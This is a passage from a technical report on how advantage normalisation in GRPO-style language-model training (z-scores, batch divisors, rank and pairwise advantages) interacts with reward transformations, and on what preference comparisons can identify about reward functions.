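The $\epsilon$ cancels, so a penalty of 0.1 and a penalty of one millionth have the same effect. In a group with six right and six wrong answers, a wrong answer gets −1, so the update pushes down an unnecessary zoom more than three times as hard as that wrong answer. With leave-one-out advantages, the penalised response would get $-\epsilon$ and the others $\epsilon/11$. The example is hypothetical, since the researchers rewarded their agents only for correct answers, but many rewards combine correctness with small penalties.

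Some programs compute the standard deviation with a divisor of $G-1$ instead of $G$, which changes the z-score of −3.32 to −3.18. This multiplies every z-score in a group of 12 by the same constant, so the invariance class stays the same.

The problem remains if the program divides by the range, or any other measure of spread that scales with the rewards, instead of the standard deviation. An estimator that ignores scale gives the same advantages however close $\epsilon$ gets to zero. When $\epsilon$ is exactly zero, all the rewards are equal and all the advantages are zero, so the advantages jump at that point.

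*Plan-R1* (2025), which treats trajectory planning as language modelling, describes z-scoring as implicitly weighting each group by $1/s$ and warns that this can distort training when reward scales express priorities. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) makes a related point about control tasks, where starting situations whose returns barely vary receive as much weight as those from which the policy has the most to learn.

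With right-or-wrong rewards, these weights vary much less. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* calculates that a group of up to 16 responses with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The largest possible value is 0.5, so z-scoring changes the relative weight of two such groups by at most a factor of about two. The standard deviation of a learned reward has no such minimum, because a reward model can give 12 similar responses scores that differ only in the third decimal place.

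### One divisor for the whole batch

Z-scoring also cancels weights that an engineer gives to particular prompts. Lin and colleagues train their agents on several versions of a photo, and multiply the advantages for one version by a factor that grows with the agent's accuracy on the others. Dividing by each group's own standard deviation would remove this factor. They therefore divide all $M$ advantages in a batch by their common root mean square,

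$$s_{\mathcal B} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}A_m^2}.$$

Dividing ordinary mean-centred advantages in this way removes one common scale, and the per-prompt shifts still cancel. If two sets of rewards give the same scaled advantages, the centred rewards in one set equal those in the other multiplied by the ratio of the two divisors, which is the same for every prompt. The rewards can therefore differ only by per-prompt shifts and one positive factor for the whole batch.

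Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, also recommend combining a group mean with a batch-wide standard deviation, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes a setting for it. But the batch-wide standard deviation can be computed before or after centring the rewards. *REINFORCE++*, a page in the documentation of the training library Swift, computes it before centring. When all groups have the same size, its square is the average variance within prompts plus the variance of the prompts' mean rewards, which includes any arbitrary offsets between prompts.

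With that divisor, different constants added to different prompts' rewards still cancel in the numerators, but they change the divisor itself. The advantages keep their proportions across the batch, and the step becomes longer or shorter. Strictly, then, an affine map leaves the advantages unchanged only if it is the same for every prompt.

If a program also subtracts the batch mean, the whole batch acts as a single large group. The proof for z-scores then applies to the batch, and the invariance class is again one common positive affine map. Unequal shifts also change the proportions between the advantages, as in the earlier example of a batch-mean baseline.

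In that example, the running group shares a batch with a second prompt whose rewards are 4, 4, 6 and 6. The table extends the example by showing the advantage of response d before and after the second prompt's rewards change.

| Subtract | Divide by | d at first | Second prompt plus 10 | Second prompt tripled | Invariance class |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Group mean | Group standard deviation | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | Per-prompt positive affine maps |
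| Group mean | Root mean square of centred rewards in the batch | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.20 | Per-prompt shifts and one common positive scale |
| Group mean | Standard deviation of original rewards in the batch | 1.41 | 0.45 | 0.43 | One common positive affine map |
| Batch mean | Standard deviation of original rewards in the batch | 0.71 | −0.52 | −0.50 | One common positive affine map |

Replacing every reward in both groups by $3r+10$ would leave all four estimators' advantages unchanged.

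*SeeUPO* (2026), which trains agents on multi-turn tasks, normalises advantages instead of rewards, using their mean and standard deviation over the batch. If the advantages are already centred by prompt, their batch mean is zero and their standard deviation equals the root mean square in the second row. *SeeUPO* proves that this normalisation leaves the best policy for each update unchanged, because the same two constants apply to every sample. The proof does not cover group standard deviations, which differ between prompts.

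A batch-wide divisor keeps the relative sizes of reward gaps on different prompts, but it can produce much larger advantages than a group divisor. Liu and colleagues warn that dividing by a very small standard deviation amplifies the update when nearly all the responses to a prompt are right, or nearly all wrong. With rewards of 0 and 1 and their groups of eight, this amplification is limited to a z-score of −2.65 for a single wrong answer. If only one response in their batches of 1,024 is wrong, centring by prompt and dividing by the batch's root mean square gives it an advantage of about −30.

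## Rank and pairwise advantages, and when they ignore every increasing transform

Dividing by the group's or the batch's standard deviation changes the size of the gaps between a prompt's rewards but keeps their proportions. A rank advantage discards the proportions too, because the program sorts the group by reward and gives each position a fixed value.

GOPO (Group Ordinal Policy Optimization), which Choi and colleagues introduced in February 2026 as a replacement for GRPO's z-score, uses equally spaced values from 2 to −2. If $\rho(i)$ is the position of response $i$, counting from 1 for the highest reward to $G$ for the lowest, its advantage is

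$$A_i = 2 - \frac{4\,(\rho(i)-1)}{G-1}.$$

Advantages at neighbouring ranks differ by $4/(G-1)$, which is 1.33 in a group of four and 0.57 in a group of eight. In the running example, rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5 get advantages of −2, −0.67, 0.67 and 2. Choi and colleagues chose the end points, −2 and 2, to match two standard deviations on the z-score scale.

### Why every increasing transform cancels

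A response's position is one more than the number of responses that score higher:

$$\rho(i) = 1 + \#\{j : r_j > r_i\}.$$

If $f$ is strictly increasing, then $f(r_j) > f(r_i)$ exactly when $r_j > r_i$, so every count and every advantage stays the same. This holds for any spacing of the values, and $f$ need not be continuous. Since the program ranks each group separately, $f$ can also differ from prompt to prompt.

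Conversely, suppose $f$ leaves the advantages unchanged in every group, and let $a < b$ be two reward values. In a group that contains both, the response with reward $b$ has the higher advantage. After applying $f$, it would have the lower advantage if $f(b) < f(a)$ and the same advantage if $f(b) = f(a)$. So $f(b) > f(a)$, and $f$ is strictly increasing.

Changing the rewards by different amounts also leaves rank advantages unchanged if the rewards stay in the same order. For example, adding 100 to the reward of response d changes none of the four rank advantages.

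### An order-preserving change that reverses an update

Squaring is an increasing transform for the running group because none of its rewards is negative. It turns the rewards into 0, 1, 4 and 25. The mean rises to 7.5, but response c's reward is only 4, so its z-score falls from 0 to −0.34. The transform $\log(1+r)$ compresses the top of the scale and gives 0, 0.69, 1.10 and 1.79. The mean is then 0.90, and c's z-score is +0.31.

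| Response | Reward | z-score | z-score after squaring | z-score after log(1 + r) | GOPO, all three cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| a | 0 | −1.07 | −0.73 | −1.38 | −2.00 |
| b | 1 | −0.53 | −0.64 | −0.31 | −0.67 |
| c | 2 | 0 | −0.34 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| d | 5 | 1.60 | 1.71 | 1.38 | 2.00 |

With z-scores, training makes c less likely after squaring and more likely after taking logarithms, although both transforms preserve the ranking of the responses. The same can happen to any response that is neither the best nor the worst in its group. Stretching the gaps above it can raise the group mean above its reward, and stretching the gaps below it can lower the mean below its reward. Taking logarithms to reduce the effect of outliers can therefore also change which responses the update reinforces.

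Rank advantages avoid this by ignoring the size of reward gaps, which may be informative. If c's reward were 1.01 instead of 2, b and c would both have z-scores of about −0.39, but their GOPO advantages would still be −0.67 and 0.67. Choi and colleagues intend this effect and describe it as amplifying small but reliable differences. Whether a difference of 0.01 is reliable depends on the reward model.

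### Pairwise differences, probabilities and signs

Several methods compute advantages by comparing each response with every other response in the group. The quantity they average over these pairs determines which reward transformations leave the advantages unchanged.

Averaging the reward differences $r_i - r_j$ over the other responses gives the leave-one-out advantage, and dividing their sum by $G$ instead gives the mean-centred advantage. Shifts are the only reward transformations that leave either advantage unchanged.

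Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Range-GRPO*, start from this identity but replace each reward with an interval of plausible values. They multiply each difference between interval midpoints by

$$\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda},$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are half the widths of the two intervals and $\lambda$ is a positive constant, so uncertain comparisons count for less. In their illustration, three responses have midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43. Mean-centring gives the middle response an advantage of −0.0067. The top response has a wide interval, so the comparison that the middle response loses gets a weight of 0.72 and the one it wins gets 0.94, which raises its advantage to +0.0025. The sign changes because of information about uncertainty, and not because the method ignores more transforms. If the widths stay fixed, only a common shift of all the midpoints leaves these advantages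 unchanged.

A second option is to average the Bradley–Terry win probabilities, $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$. Here too, only shifts leave the advantages unchanged, even though the probabilities look ordinal because they describe which response wins. If one response in a group has reward $a$ and all the others have reward $b$, the first response's average win probability is $\sigma(a-b)$. A transform $f$ that leaves this unchanged for every $a$ and $b$ must satisfy $f(a)-f(b) = a-b$, so $f$ is a shift.

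These averages depend on the scale of the rewards. When all the gaps are small, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + z/4$, and the averages, minus one half, are nearly proportional to reward differences. When all the gaps are large, every probability is close to 0 or 1, and only the order of the rewards matters. Response c in the running group has an average win probability of 0.55. Tripling the rewards raises it to 0.65, and scaling them up further moves it towards 2/3, the fraction of the other responses that c beats.

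Averaging only the signs of the differences gives that ordinal limit at any scale. For response $i$, the signs sum to the number of responses below it minus the number above it, which is twice its centred rank. The averaged signs are therefore a rescaled rank advantage, and no increasing transform changes them.

| Response | Average difference | Average win probability minus ½ | Average sign |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
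| a | −2.67 | −0.37 | −1.00 |
| b | −1.33 | −0.16 | −0.33 |
| c | 0 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| d | 4.00 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

*Pref-GRPO* (2025), which trains image generators, includes an experiment that replaces a reward model's scores with win rates within the group. A response's win rate is the share of the others that it outscores, so it carries the same information as the average sign. With the same reward model, the conversion substantially reduced a drift towards dark images that appeared when training maximised the scores directly. GRPO's z-scores already ignore shift and scale, so the conversion mainly removed the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

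Gao and colleagues derive how mean-centring changes the balance between a win rate and an ordinary reward when the two are added. Centring multiplies the expected gradient of the ordinary reward by $(G-1)/G$ but leaves that of the win rate unchanged, because a group's mean win rate is always one half, whatever the policy does. The weight of the win rate relative to the rest of the reward therefore grows by a factor of $G/(G-1)$, which is 2 in groups of two and 1.14 in groups of eight.

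### Judgements that never were scores

A pairwise judge compares two responses and picks the better one. *Pref-GRPO*'s main method turns these decisions into win rates without any scalar reward, so there is no reward to transform. If the judge also outputs a probability, a count of wins depends only on whether that probability is above one half. An increasing recalibration that keeps 50% at 50% therefore leaves the count unchanged, but it would change an average of the probabilities.

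Comparing every pair in a group of eight takes 28 judge calls per query. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) instead compares responses in small sets and sends the winners on to further rounds. This reduced the judge calls to 21 per query and the training time from 89 hours to 68.

Direct judgements need not be consistent with any score. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) gives the condition under which preference margins, which measure how strongly one option beats another, are reward differences. The margin of x over z must equal the margin of x over y plus the margin of y over z. A judge who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x violates this condition. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that majority votes can form such a cycle even when each voter is consistent. In a group of those three responses, each wins one comparison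 and loses one, so all three have a win rate of one half and an advantage of zero.

Signs fail the condition even without a cycle. In the running group, d beats c by 1 and c beats b by 1, but d beats b by 1 instead of 2.

### Ties and merged scores

GOPO's formula needs a rule for tied rewards. Many sorting routines keep tied items in their original order, which would give four responses with equal rewards the advantages 2, 0.67, −0.67 and −2 according to their order in the list. If that order is random, the error averages out over many groups, but it adds noise to every update. Giving tied responses the average of their positions removes this noise by making all four advantages zero. The identity between signs and centred ranks also holds for average ranks.

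The rule for ties makes a large difference in the earlier example of 12 correct responses, one of which incurs a tiny penalty $\epsilon$. With average ranks, the penalised response gets −2 on GOPO's scale and each of the others gets 0.18. If the program instead breaks ties by list order, the 11 equally good responses get values from 2 down to −1.64. Average ranks do not solve the problem with tiny penalties, because the penalised response still has 11 times the weight of each of the others, as it did with z-scores, however small $\epsilon$ is.

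If the values for different positions are unevenly spaced, it is better to average tied items' values than their positions. Ollivier, Arnold and colleagues (2011) do this in *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms*, a general theory of rank-based optimisation, by averaging each tied item's value over all possible orders of the tied items.

Strictly increasing transforms never create ties, but rounding and clipping can. Capping the running group's rewards at 3 changes d's reward but not the ranks. Capping them at 1.5 makes c and d equal, and their GOPO advantages change from 0.67 and 2 to 1.33 each. A cap preserves the ranks only if at most one response in the group reaches it.

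Rounding can also make a strictly increasing function map different scores to the same value. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, the logistic function rounds to exactly 1 for every input above about 6.2, so applying it before ranking would make rewards of 7 and 12 tie.

Ties are frequent when a language model judge scores each response separately. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that a judge with a scale from 0 to 100 used only about 20 distinct values and gave equal scores to 66.5% of pairs. Asking the same judge to compare the two responses directly recovered much of the missing order. On 3,662 tied pairs where the reference labels ranked one response higher, the judge made a decision 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. No rule for ties could have recovered this order from the scores alone, because the tied responses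 had identical scores.

### Origins in evolution strategies

Rank advantages are older than language-model training. Evolution strategies, a family of optimisers from the 1960s, generate a batch of candidate solutions, evaluate each one's fitness and use the best to produce the next batch. Many of these methods use only the order of the fitness values.

Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Evolution Strategies*, keep a probability distribution over candidates instead of a population, and improve it by a gradient step. With $z_k$ for the $k$-th best of $\lambda$ candidates, their estimate is

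$$\sum_{k=1}^{\lambda} u_k\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_k).$$

This is the policy-gradient estimate from the start of the report, with candidates in place of responses and a fixed utility $u_k$ for each rank in place of the advantage. They replace fitness with ranked utilities, which they call fitness shaping, so that increasing transforms of the fitness make no difference. Ackermann and Peluchetti (2026), in *Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers*, still list rank-based shaping among the transformations that practitioners apply.

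Natural Evolution Strategies started from the goal of raising expected fitness and added ranks as a practical improvement. Ollivier and colleagues later identified the objective that the rank-based update follows. Their framework, Information-Geometric Optimization (IGO), starts from the requirement that increasing transforms of the fitness leave the update unchanged. It replaces each candidate's fitness with a function of its quantile under the current distribution, then follows the natural gradient, which measures the length of a step by how much the distribution changes rather than by how far its parameters move.

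### The spacing is a free choice

Both lines of work leave the values for the ranks to the designer. Wierstra and colleagues call them a free parameter. Their own utilities fall off logarithmically from the best candidate and are equal for the whole lower half:

$$u_k = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\ \log(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}+1)-\log k\big)}{\sum_{j}\max\!\big(0,\ \log(\tfrac{\lambda}{2}+1)-\log j\big)} - \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

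IGO often uses truncation, which gives the best fraction $q$ of the candidates the same weight and the rest zero. The table applies three schemes to a group of four responses. To make the schemes comparable, it shifts each set of values to sum to zero and scales it so that the best response gets 2.

| Position | Response | Equal spacing (GOPO) | Natural Evolution Strategies | Best quarter only |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
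| 1 | d | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | c | 0.67 | 0.08 | −0.67 |
| 3 | b | −0.67 | −1.04 | −0.67 |
| 4 | a | −2.00 | −1.04 | −0.67 |

No increasing transform of the rewards can reverse the update for response c under any of these schemes, but switching schemes can. Equal spacing clearly pushes c up, the logarithmic utilities barely move it, and truncation to the best quarter pushes it down.

The order of the rewards doesn't determine which spacing scheme is right. For any strictly decreasing list of values that sums to zero, some increasing transform maps the group's rewards to those values, and mean-centring leaves them unchanged. Choosing a spacing therefore amounts to choosing an increasing transform for each group. The designer, rather than the reward model, sets the gaps between the responses' rank advantages.

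In numerical optimisation, Wierstra and colleagues report that the exact utilities were not crucial to performance, and that a linear function of rank would also work. Ollivier and colleagues, however, say that rewarding the better half of the samples is often not selective enough, and cite an optimal fraction of about 27%, or less, for minimising a sum of squares. The distribution in those problems is usually a Gaussian over a vector of numbers, so neither finding is strong evidence about language models.

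### The large-group limit

In GOPO's formula, $(\rho(i)-1)/(G-1)$ is the share of the other responses that score higher than response $i$. Those responses are independent samples from the policy that generated the group. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that a fresh sample from this policy scores higher than response $y$. If ties have probability zero, the share has an expected value of $q(y)$ and approaches it as the group grows, so the advantage approaches

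$$A(y) = 2 - 4\,q(y).$$

A response's value is its reward quantile under the current policy, rescaled to run from −2 to 2. A median response gets 0, and one in the top 10% gets at least 1.6. The estimate is noisy in small groups, and the GOPO advantage of a median response has a standard deviation of 0.76 in groups of eight, compared with 0.25 in groups of 64.

With equal spacing, the expected advantage of a given response is $2-4q(y)$ at every group size. Vojnovic and Yun showed that z-scored training with groups of two maximises how often the policy outscores the old policy, but with very large groups it optimises expected reward. GOPO's advantages in a group of two are 2 and −2, twice the z-scores, and the expected gradient is the same for larger groups. Apart from effects such as clipping, GOPO therefore trains the policy to outscore the old policy as often as possible at any group size.

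In the earlier example of a risky and a safe style of answer, z-scored training favours the risky style once groups are large enough. GOPO makes the risky style rarer at any group size, because that style loses to the safe one 70% of the time.

For unevenly spaced values, the expected advantage depends on group size, and Ollivier and colleagues prove convergence to the quantile form only as the number of samples tends to infinity. The ordinary law of large numbers is not enough, because each sample's weight depends on all the other samples and jumps when two samples swap ranks. Their proof doesn't give a sufficient sample size, which they expect to be larger than those in common use.

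The quantiles must come from the policy before the update. If they moved with the policy during the gradient step, the average value would stay constant and the gradient would be zero, because half of a policy's samples are always below its own median. IGO avoids this by holding the quantile function fixed during each step and recomputing it for the next.

### When the reward quantile improves

The target changes after every step, so raising the average value at each step does not by itself guarantee progress. For truncation weights, which reward the best fraction $q$ of responses, Ollivier and colleagues prove that the corresponding quantile, the reward threshold that separates those responses from the rest, never falls. Their result assumes infinitely many samples and infinitely small steps. Akimoto and Ollivier (2013), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, extend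 it to steps of finite size.

Let $T$ be the set of responses in the top fraction $q$ under the old policy. Each response in $T$ has weight $W = 1/q$ and every other response has weight 0. A step of size $\delta$, between 0 and 1, chooses the new policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\log \pi(y)] + \delta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[W(y)\log \pi(y)].$$

The first term is largest when the policy does not change, and the second rewards a higher probability for the responses in $T$. Because the new policy maximises the sum, the second expectation must rise by enough to pay for any fall in the first. Jensen's inequality for the logarithm then gives

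$$\pi_{\text{new}}(T) \ge q\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1-\delta}{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{new}})\Big) \ge q,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. At least a fraction $q$ of the new policy's responses reach the old threshold, so the new threshold is at least as high.

For a tabular policy, the new policy is a mixture of the old one, with weight $1-\delta$, and the old one restricted to $T$, with weight $\delta$. With $q = 1/4$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the probability of producing one of the old top-quarter responses rises from 25% to $0.9 \times 25\% + 10\% = 32.5\%$. The permitted range of step sizes is the same for every reward function, which is consistent with the method being unaffected by increasing transforms.

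The guarantee needs truncation weights, an infinitely large group, a step size of at most 1 and a unique maximiser. Language-model training with GOPO meets few of these conditions. Groups are small, the values are evenly spaced, and the optimiser takes ordinary gradient steps on parameters that all prompts share.

Even spacing can fail to make progress even with infinitely large groups. Suppose a policy can only choose between three styles, each of which earns one of three rewards with equal probability:

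| Style | Possible rewards | Usually beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A |

Each style outscores the next in five of the nine possible pairings, although all three have a mean reward of 5. If the policy mostly uses A, evenly spaced rank advantages make C more common. Once C dominates, B gains, and after that A does again. Gao and colleagues describe the part of an update that comes from such zero-sum comparisons as rotational, meaning it is not the gradient of any objective. Averaged reward differences are an exception. They reduce to the reward minus its mean, so training on them would favor none of the three styles.

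## Working out what a comparison-trained reward identifies

Discarding the gaps between rewards loses information if people's judgements determined those gaps, but not if the gaps are arbitrary. Whether the judgements determined them depends on how judges choose between responses, and especially on what causes their errors.

Suppose judges compare the responses to each prompt enough times that the engineer knows every preference rate exactly, so scarce data is not a problem. The comparisons then identify a feature of the reward if every reward function that fits those rates has it. In the table, "quality" means whatever the engineer wants the reward to measure.

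| Assumption about the judges | What the comparisons fix for each prompt |
|---|---|
| Logistic link, one noise scale | Differences in quality, in units of noise |
| Logistic link, noise scale differs by prompt | Quality up to a positive affine map |
| Unknown link, very many alternatives | Quality up to a positive affine map |
| Unknown link, few alternatives | The order, and which gaps are larger |
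| No errors | The order |
| Noise differs by pair, or judges disagree | Possibly not even the intended order |

### One logistic link and one noise scale

Let $u_i$ be the quality of response $i$, and suppose that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_{ij} = \sigma\big((u_i-u_j)/\tau\big)$. The noise scale $\tau$ sets how large a difference must be before judges choose the better response reliably. Taking log-odds gives

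$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \frac{u_i-u_j}{\tau}.$$

The left side comes from the data, so the comparisons determine every difference in quality as a multiple of $\tau$. In the running example, where a, b, c and d have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 5, judges prefer b to a 73% of the time, c to b 73% of the time and d to c 95% of the time. The log-odds of these rates are 1, 1 and 3, which are the gaps between consecutive rewards.

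A gap of 1 therefore means that judges prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, but the difference in quality it represents depends on $\tau$. If the judges were more careful and $\tau$ halved, every fitted gap would double even though the responses were the same.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves that if some reward fits the log-odds exactly, it is unique up to one constant as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the responses, so judges do not have to compare every pair. If judges compared only a with b and c with d, their comparisons would not determine how the rewards of a and b compare with those of c and d.

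Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with logistic noise leave less ambiguity about the reward than comparisons without noise. A judge who always chose the better response would give the same answer for a large reward gap as for a tiny one, but a noisy judge's error rate depends on the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise, and on having enough repeated choices to know each rate exactly.

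With finite data, large reward gaps are the hardest to measure. If judges compare one pair 1,000 times, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 0.07 when the true gap is 1 and about 0.39 when it is 5. The error is larger at 5 because judges choose the worse response only about seven times in 1,000.

### A noise scale for each prompt

Judges may find the answers to some prompts harder to compare than others. Suppose that four answers to a cookery question have qualities 0, 1, 2 and 5, as do four answers to a tax question, but the noise scale is 1 for cookery and 5 for tax. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the cookery answers rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the tax answers 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1. Judges prefer the best cookery answer to the worst 99.3% of the time, but the best tax answer to the worst only 73%.

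With a noise scale $\tau_x$ for prompt $x$, the fitted reward is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{u(x,y)}{\tau_x} + C(x).$$

The comparisons cannot separate the scale $1/\tau_x$ from the quality, so each prompt's rewards determine its qualities only up to a positive affine map. Such a map preserves the ratios between the gaps, which are 1 : 1 : 3 for both questions.

Xing describes the two explanations for a weak preference as "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". The tax answers might be almost equally good, or one might contain an expensive mistake that a hurried judge would miss. More labels of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, because they only give a more precise measurement of the ratio of the quality gap to the noise scale. The number of labels needed to tell which response is better also grows roughly as the inverse square of that ratio, so for the same quality gap, five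 times the noise requires about 25 times as many labels.

### An unknown link

The logistic function is a convenient assumption, and the true link might have another shape. A weaker assumption is that the preference rate is some increasing function of the quality difference, $p_{ij} = F(u_i-u_j)$, with the same $F$ for every pair. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) calls such models Fechnerian. They include every model in which judges add independent noise from one distribution to each option's value and choose the higher total, but not nested logit, in which options in the same category share some of their noise.

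Economists have long disagreed about whether choices can determine more than a ranking of options. Early in the twentieth century, they found that consumer theory needed only such a ranking, and many concluded that the sizes of utility differences had no meaning. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) review the arguments of those who disagreed and cautiously defend the view that choices can support a cardinal scale.

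One of the clearest results on this is in Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Debreu starts from the rates at which a person chooses one option over another and assumes no particular link. For choices between two options, the theorem has three conditions:

- The rates for a pair add up to one, so $p_{ab}+p_{ba}=1$.
- For any four options, $p_{ab}\ge p_{cd}$ exactly when $p_{ac}\ge p_{bd}$.
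- The options have no holes. If the person chooses b over a less often than some rate $q$, and c over a more often than $q$, then there is another option that the person chooses over a at exactly the rate $q$.

There is then a utility function $u$, unique up to a positive affine map, such that $p_{ab}\ge p_{cd}$ exactly when $u(a)-u(b)\ge u(c)-u(d)$.

The proof of uniqueness rests on the fact that equal rates mean equal gaps, whatever the link. Take a bad response and a good one, and find a third that beats the bad one exactly as often as the good one beats it. This response lies midway between the other two in quality. Repeating the step on each half gives quarters, then eighths, and eventually a scale as fine as one likes. If another utility function $f(u)$ also fits the rates with a link of its own, it must have the same midpoints, so

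$$f\!\left(\frac{s+t}{2}\right) = \frac{f(s)+f(t)}{2}$$

for any two quality values $s$ and $t$. The only increasing functions with this property are positive affine maps.

The same reasoning works with other measurements. *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* compares utility differences by how much money a person would pay to exchange one option for another. The payments must increase with the utility difference but need not be proportional to it.

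Debreu's third condition requires a continuum of options, which a handful of responses cannot supply. In the running example, an engineer who does not know the link can tell that b is midway between a and c, because judges prefer b to a and c to b at the same rate, 73%. Judges prefer d to c more often than they prefer c to a, 95% against 88%, so d is further above c than c is above a. But if a, b and c have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, any reward above 4 for d is consistent with all six rates under some link. The z-score of c is positive if d has a reward of 4.5 and negative if d has a reward of 100, so the comparisons don't determine whether z-scored training pushes c up or down.

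If judges compare only two responses to each prompt, and each prompt may have its own link, the comparisons identify only which response is better. If all prompts share the same link $F$, a single prompt with very many responses can fix the shape of $F$ over the range of reward gaps that the prompt covers. The engineer can then use that shape to convert preference rates on other prompts into reward gaps. This leaves the rewards with one free constant per prompt but only one free scale for the whole dataset.

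Fitting a logistic link when the true link is different distorts the estimated quality gaps. If the true link is the normal cumulative distribution function, quality gaps of 1 and 2 produce preference rates of 84.1% and 97.7%. The log-odds of those rates are 1.67 and 3.76, so the second gap appears 2.25 times as large as the first instead of twice as large. No affine map can undo this distortion, so z-scoring does not remove it.

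Choices between gambles offer another way to fix the scale. Skalse and colleagues show that noiseless preferences between lotteries over outcomes determine expected-utility values up to a positive affine map, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. If a judge is indifferent between response c for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of d and a 60% chance of a, then the value of c lies 40% of the way from that of a to that of d. Ordinary comparisons between two finished responses don't provide this information.

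### Judges who never choose the worse response

If judges always prefer the better response, every preference rate is 0 or 1, whatever the size of the quality gap. Any increasing transform of the quality scores gives the same choices, so the comparisons identify only their order.

When one response in a pair is preferred 100% of the time, no finite rewards minimise the Bradley–Terry loss for that pair. The loss is 0.31 at a reward gap of 1, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so training would keep widening the gap if nothing stopped it. In practice, training still assigns finite rewards, and the gap between them depends on the weight decay, when training stops and how sharply the network can distinguish the two texts.

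Suppose that noiseless judges compare all six pairs in the running group, and that the engineer adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i r_i^2$ to the total loss to keep the rewards finite. This regulariser then sets both the scale and the spacing of the fitted rewards. The true gaps from a to b, b to c and c to d are 1, 1 and 3, but with $\lambda = 0.1$ the fitted gaps are 1.58, 1.42 and 1.58. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.01 roughly doubles all three fitted gaps without changing their pattern.

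Mohri and Zhong (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* that training can fail to learn even the order of two similar responses when the network has to give them almost the same score. If the network cannot separate their scores by more than 0.01, its loss on the pair is at best 0.688, while giving both the same score gives a loss of 0.693. A fit can therefore be within 0.005 of the lowest achievable loss without ranking the pair correctly. They propose requiring a minimum score gap that grows with the difference in meaning between the responses. This helps the network learn the order, but the size of the gap then partly reflects the engineer's choice of margin.

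Engineers can also create this situation by processing the labels. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that many pipelines collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice. Majorities of 73% and 95% then both become 100%, which erases the evidence about which gap is larger.

### Noise that differs between pairs

Judges may also find one pair of responses harder to compare than another pair for the same prompt. A spelling mistake is easy to see, while a false claim in fluent prose may take an hour to check. Xing models this by writing the log-odds as

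$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}\,(u_i-u_j).$$

Here $\beta_{ij}$ is the judges' sensitivity to the difference, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency, such as favouring longer answers. The form comes from the theory of rational inattention, which assumes that careful evaluation takes effort and that people try to limit that effort.

In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have qualities 2, 1 and 0, and judges have no default tendencies. The log-odds in favour of the better response are $\varepsilon$ for A against B, $\varepsilon$ for A against C and $5\varepsilon$ for B against C, so a majority prefers the better response in every pair. But no reward can fit all three values, because the reward gap between A and C must equal the A-B gap plus the B-C gap, which is $6\varepsilon$ rather than $\varepsilon$.

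The Bradley–Terry loss has to compromise. When $\varepsilon$ is small, $\sigma(z)$ is close to $\tfrac12+z/4$. If judges see each pair equally often, setting C's reward to zero gives two conditions for the other rewards,

$$2r_A-r_B = 2\varepsilon, \qquad 2r_B-r_A = 4\varepsilon,$$

with the solution $r_A = 8\varepsilon/3$ and $r_B = 10\varepsilon/3$. The fit spreads the discrepancy of $5\varepsilon$ equally over the three pairs. The share that falls on A and B is $5\varepsilon/3$, which is more than A's lead of $\varepsilon$, so B ends up ahead.

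The reversal also occurs with larger preferences. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, solving the exact conditions gives rewards of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

| Pair | Difference in quality | Sensitivity | Judges who prefer the first | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

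More data would not correct this, since the calculation already uses exact preference rates. Rank-based advantages would not help either, because the fitted reward has the wrong order.

The comparisons themselves contain the right order here. If there are no default tendencies and sensitivity is positive on every pair, the majority prefers the better response in each pair, so counting pairwise wins puts A first. Xing also proves that any reward consistent with those majorities could have produced the same rates under suitable sensitivities, so the majorities identify only the order. If default tendencies can also vary freely, any reward fits the data, including one that reverses every pair.

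### Why the fit follows average win rates

A general theorem about the Bradley–Terry fit explains the reversal. For each response $y$, define its Borda count as the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative,

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big],$$

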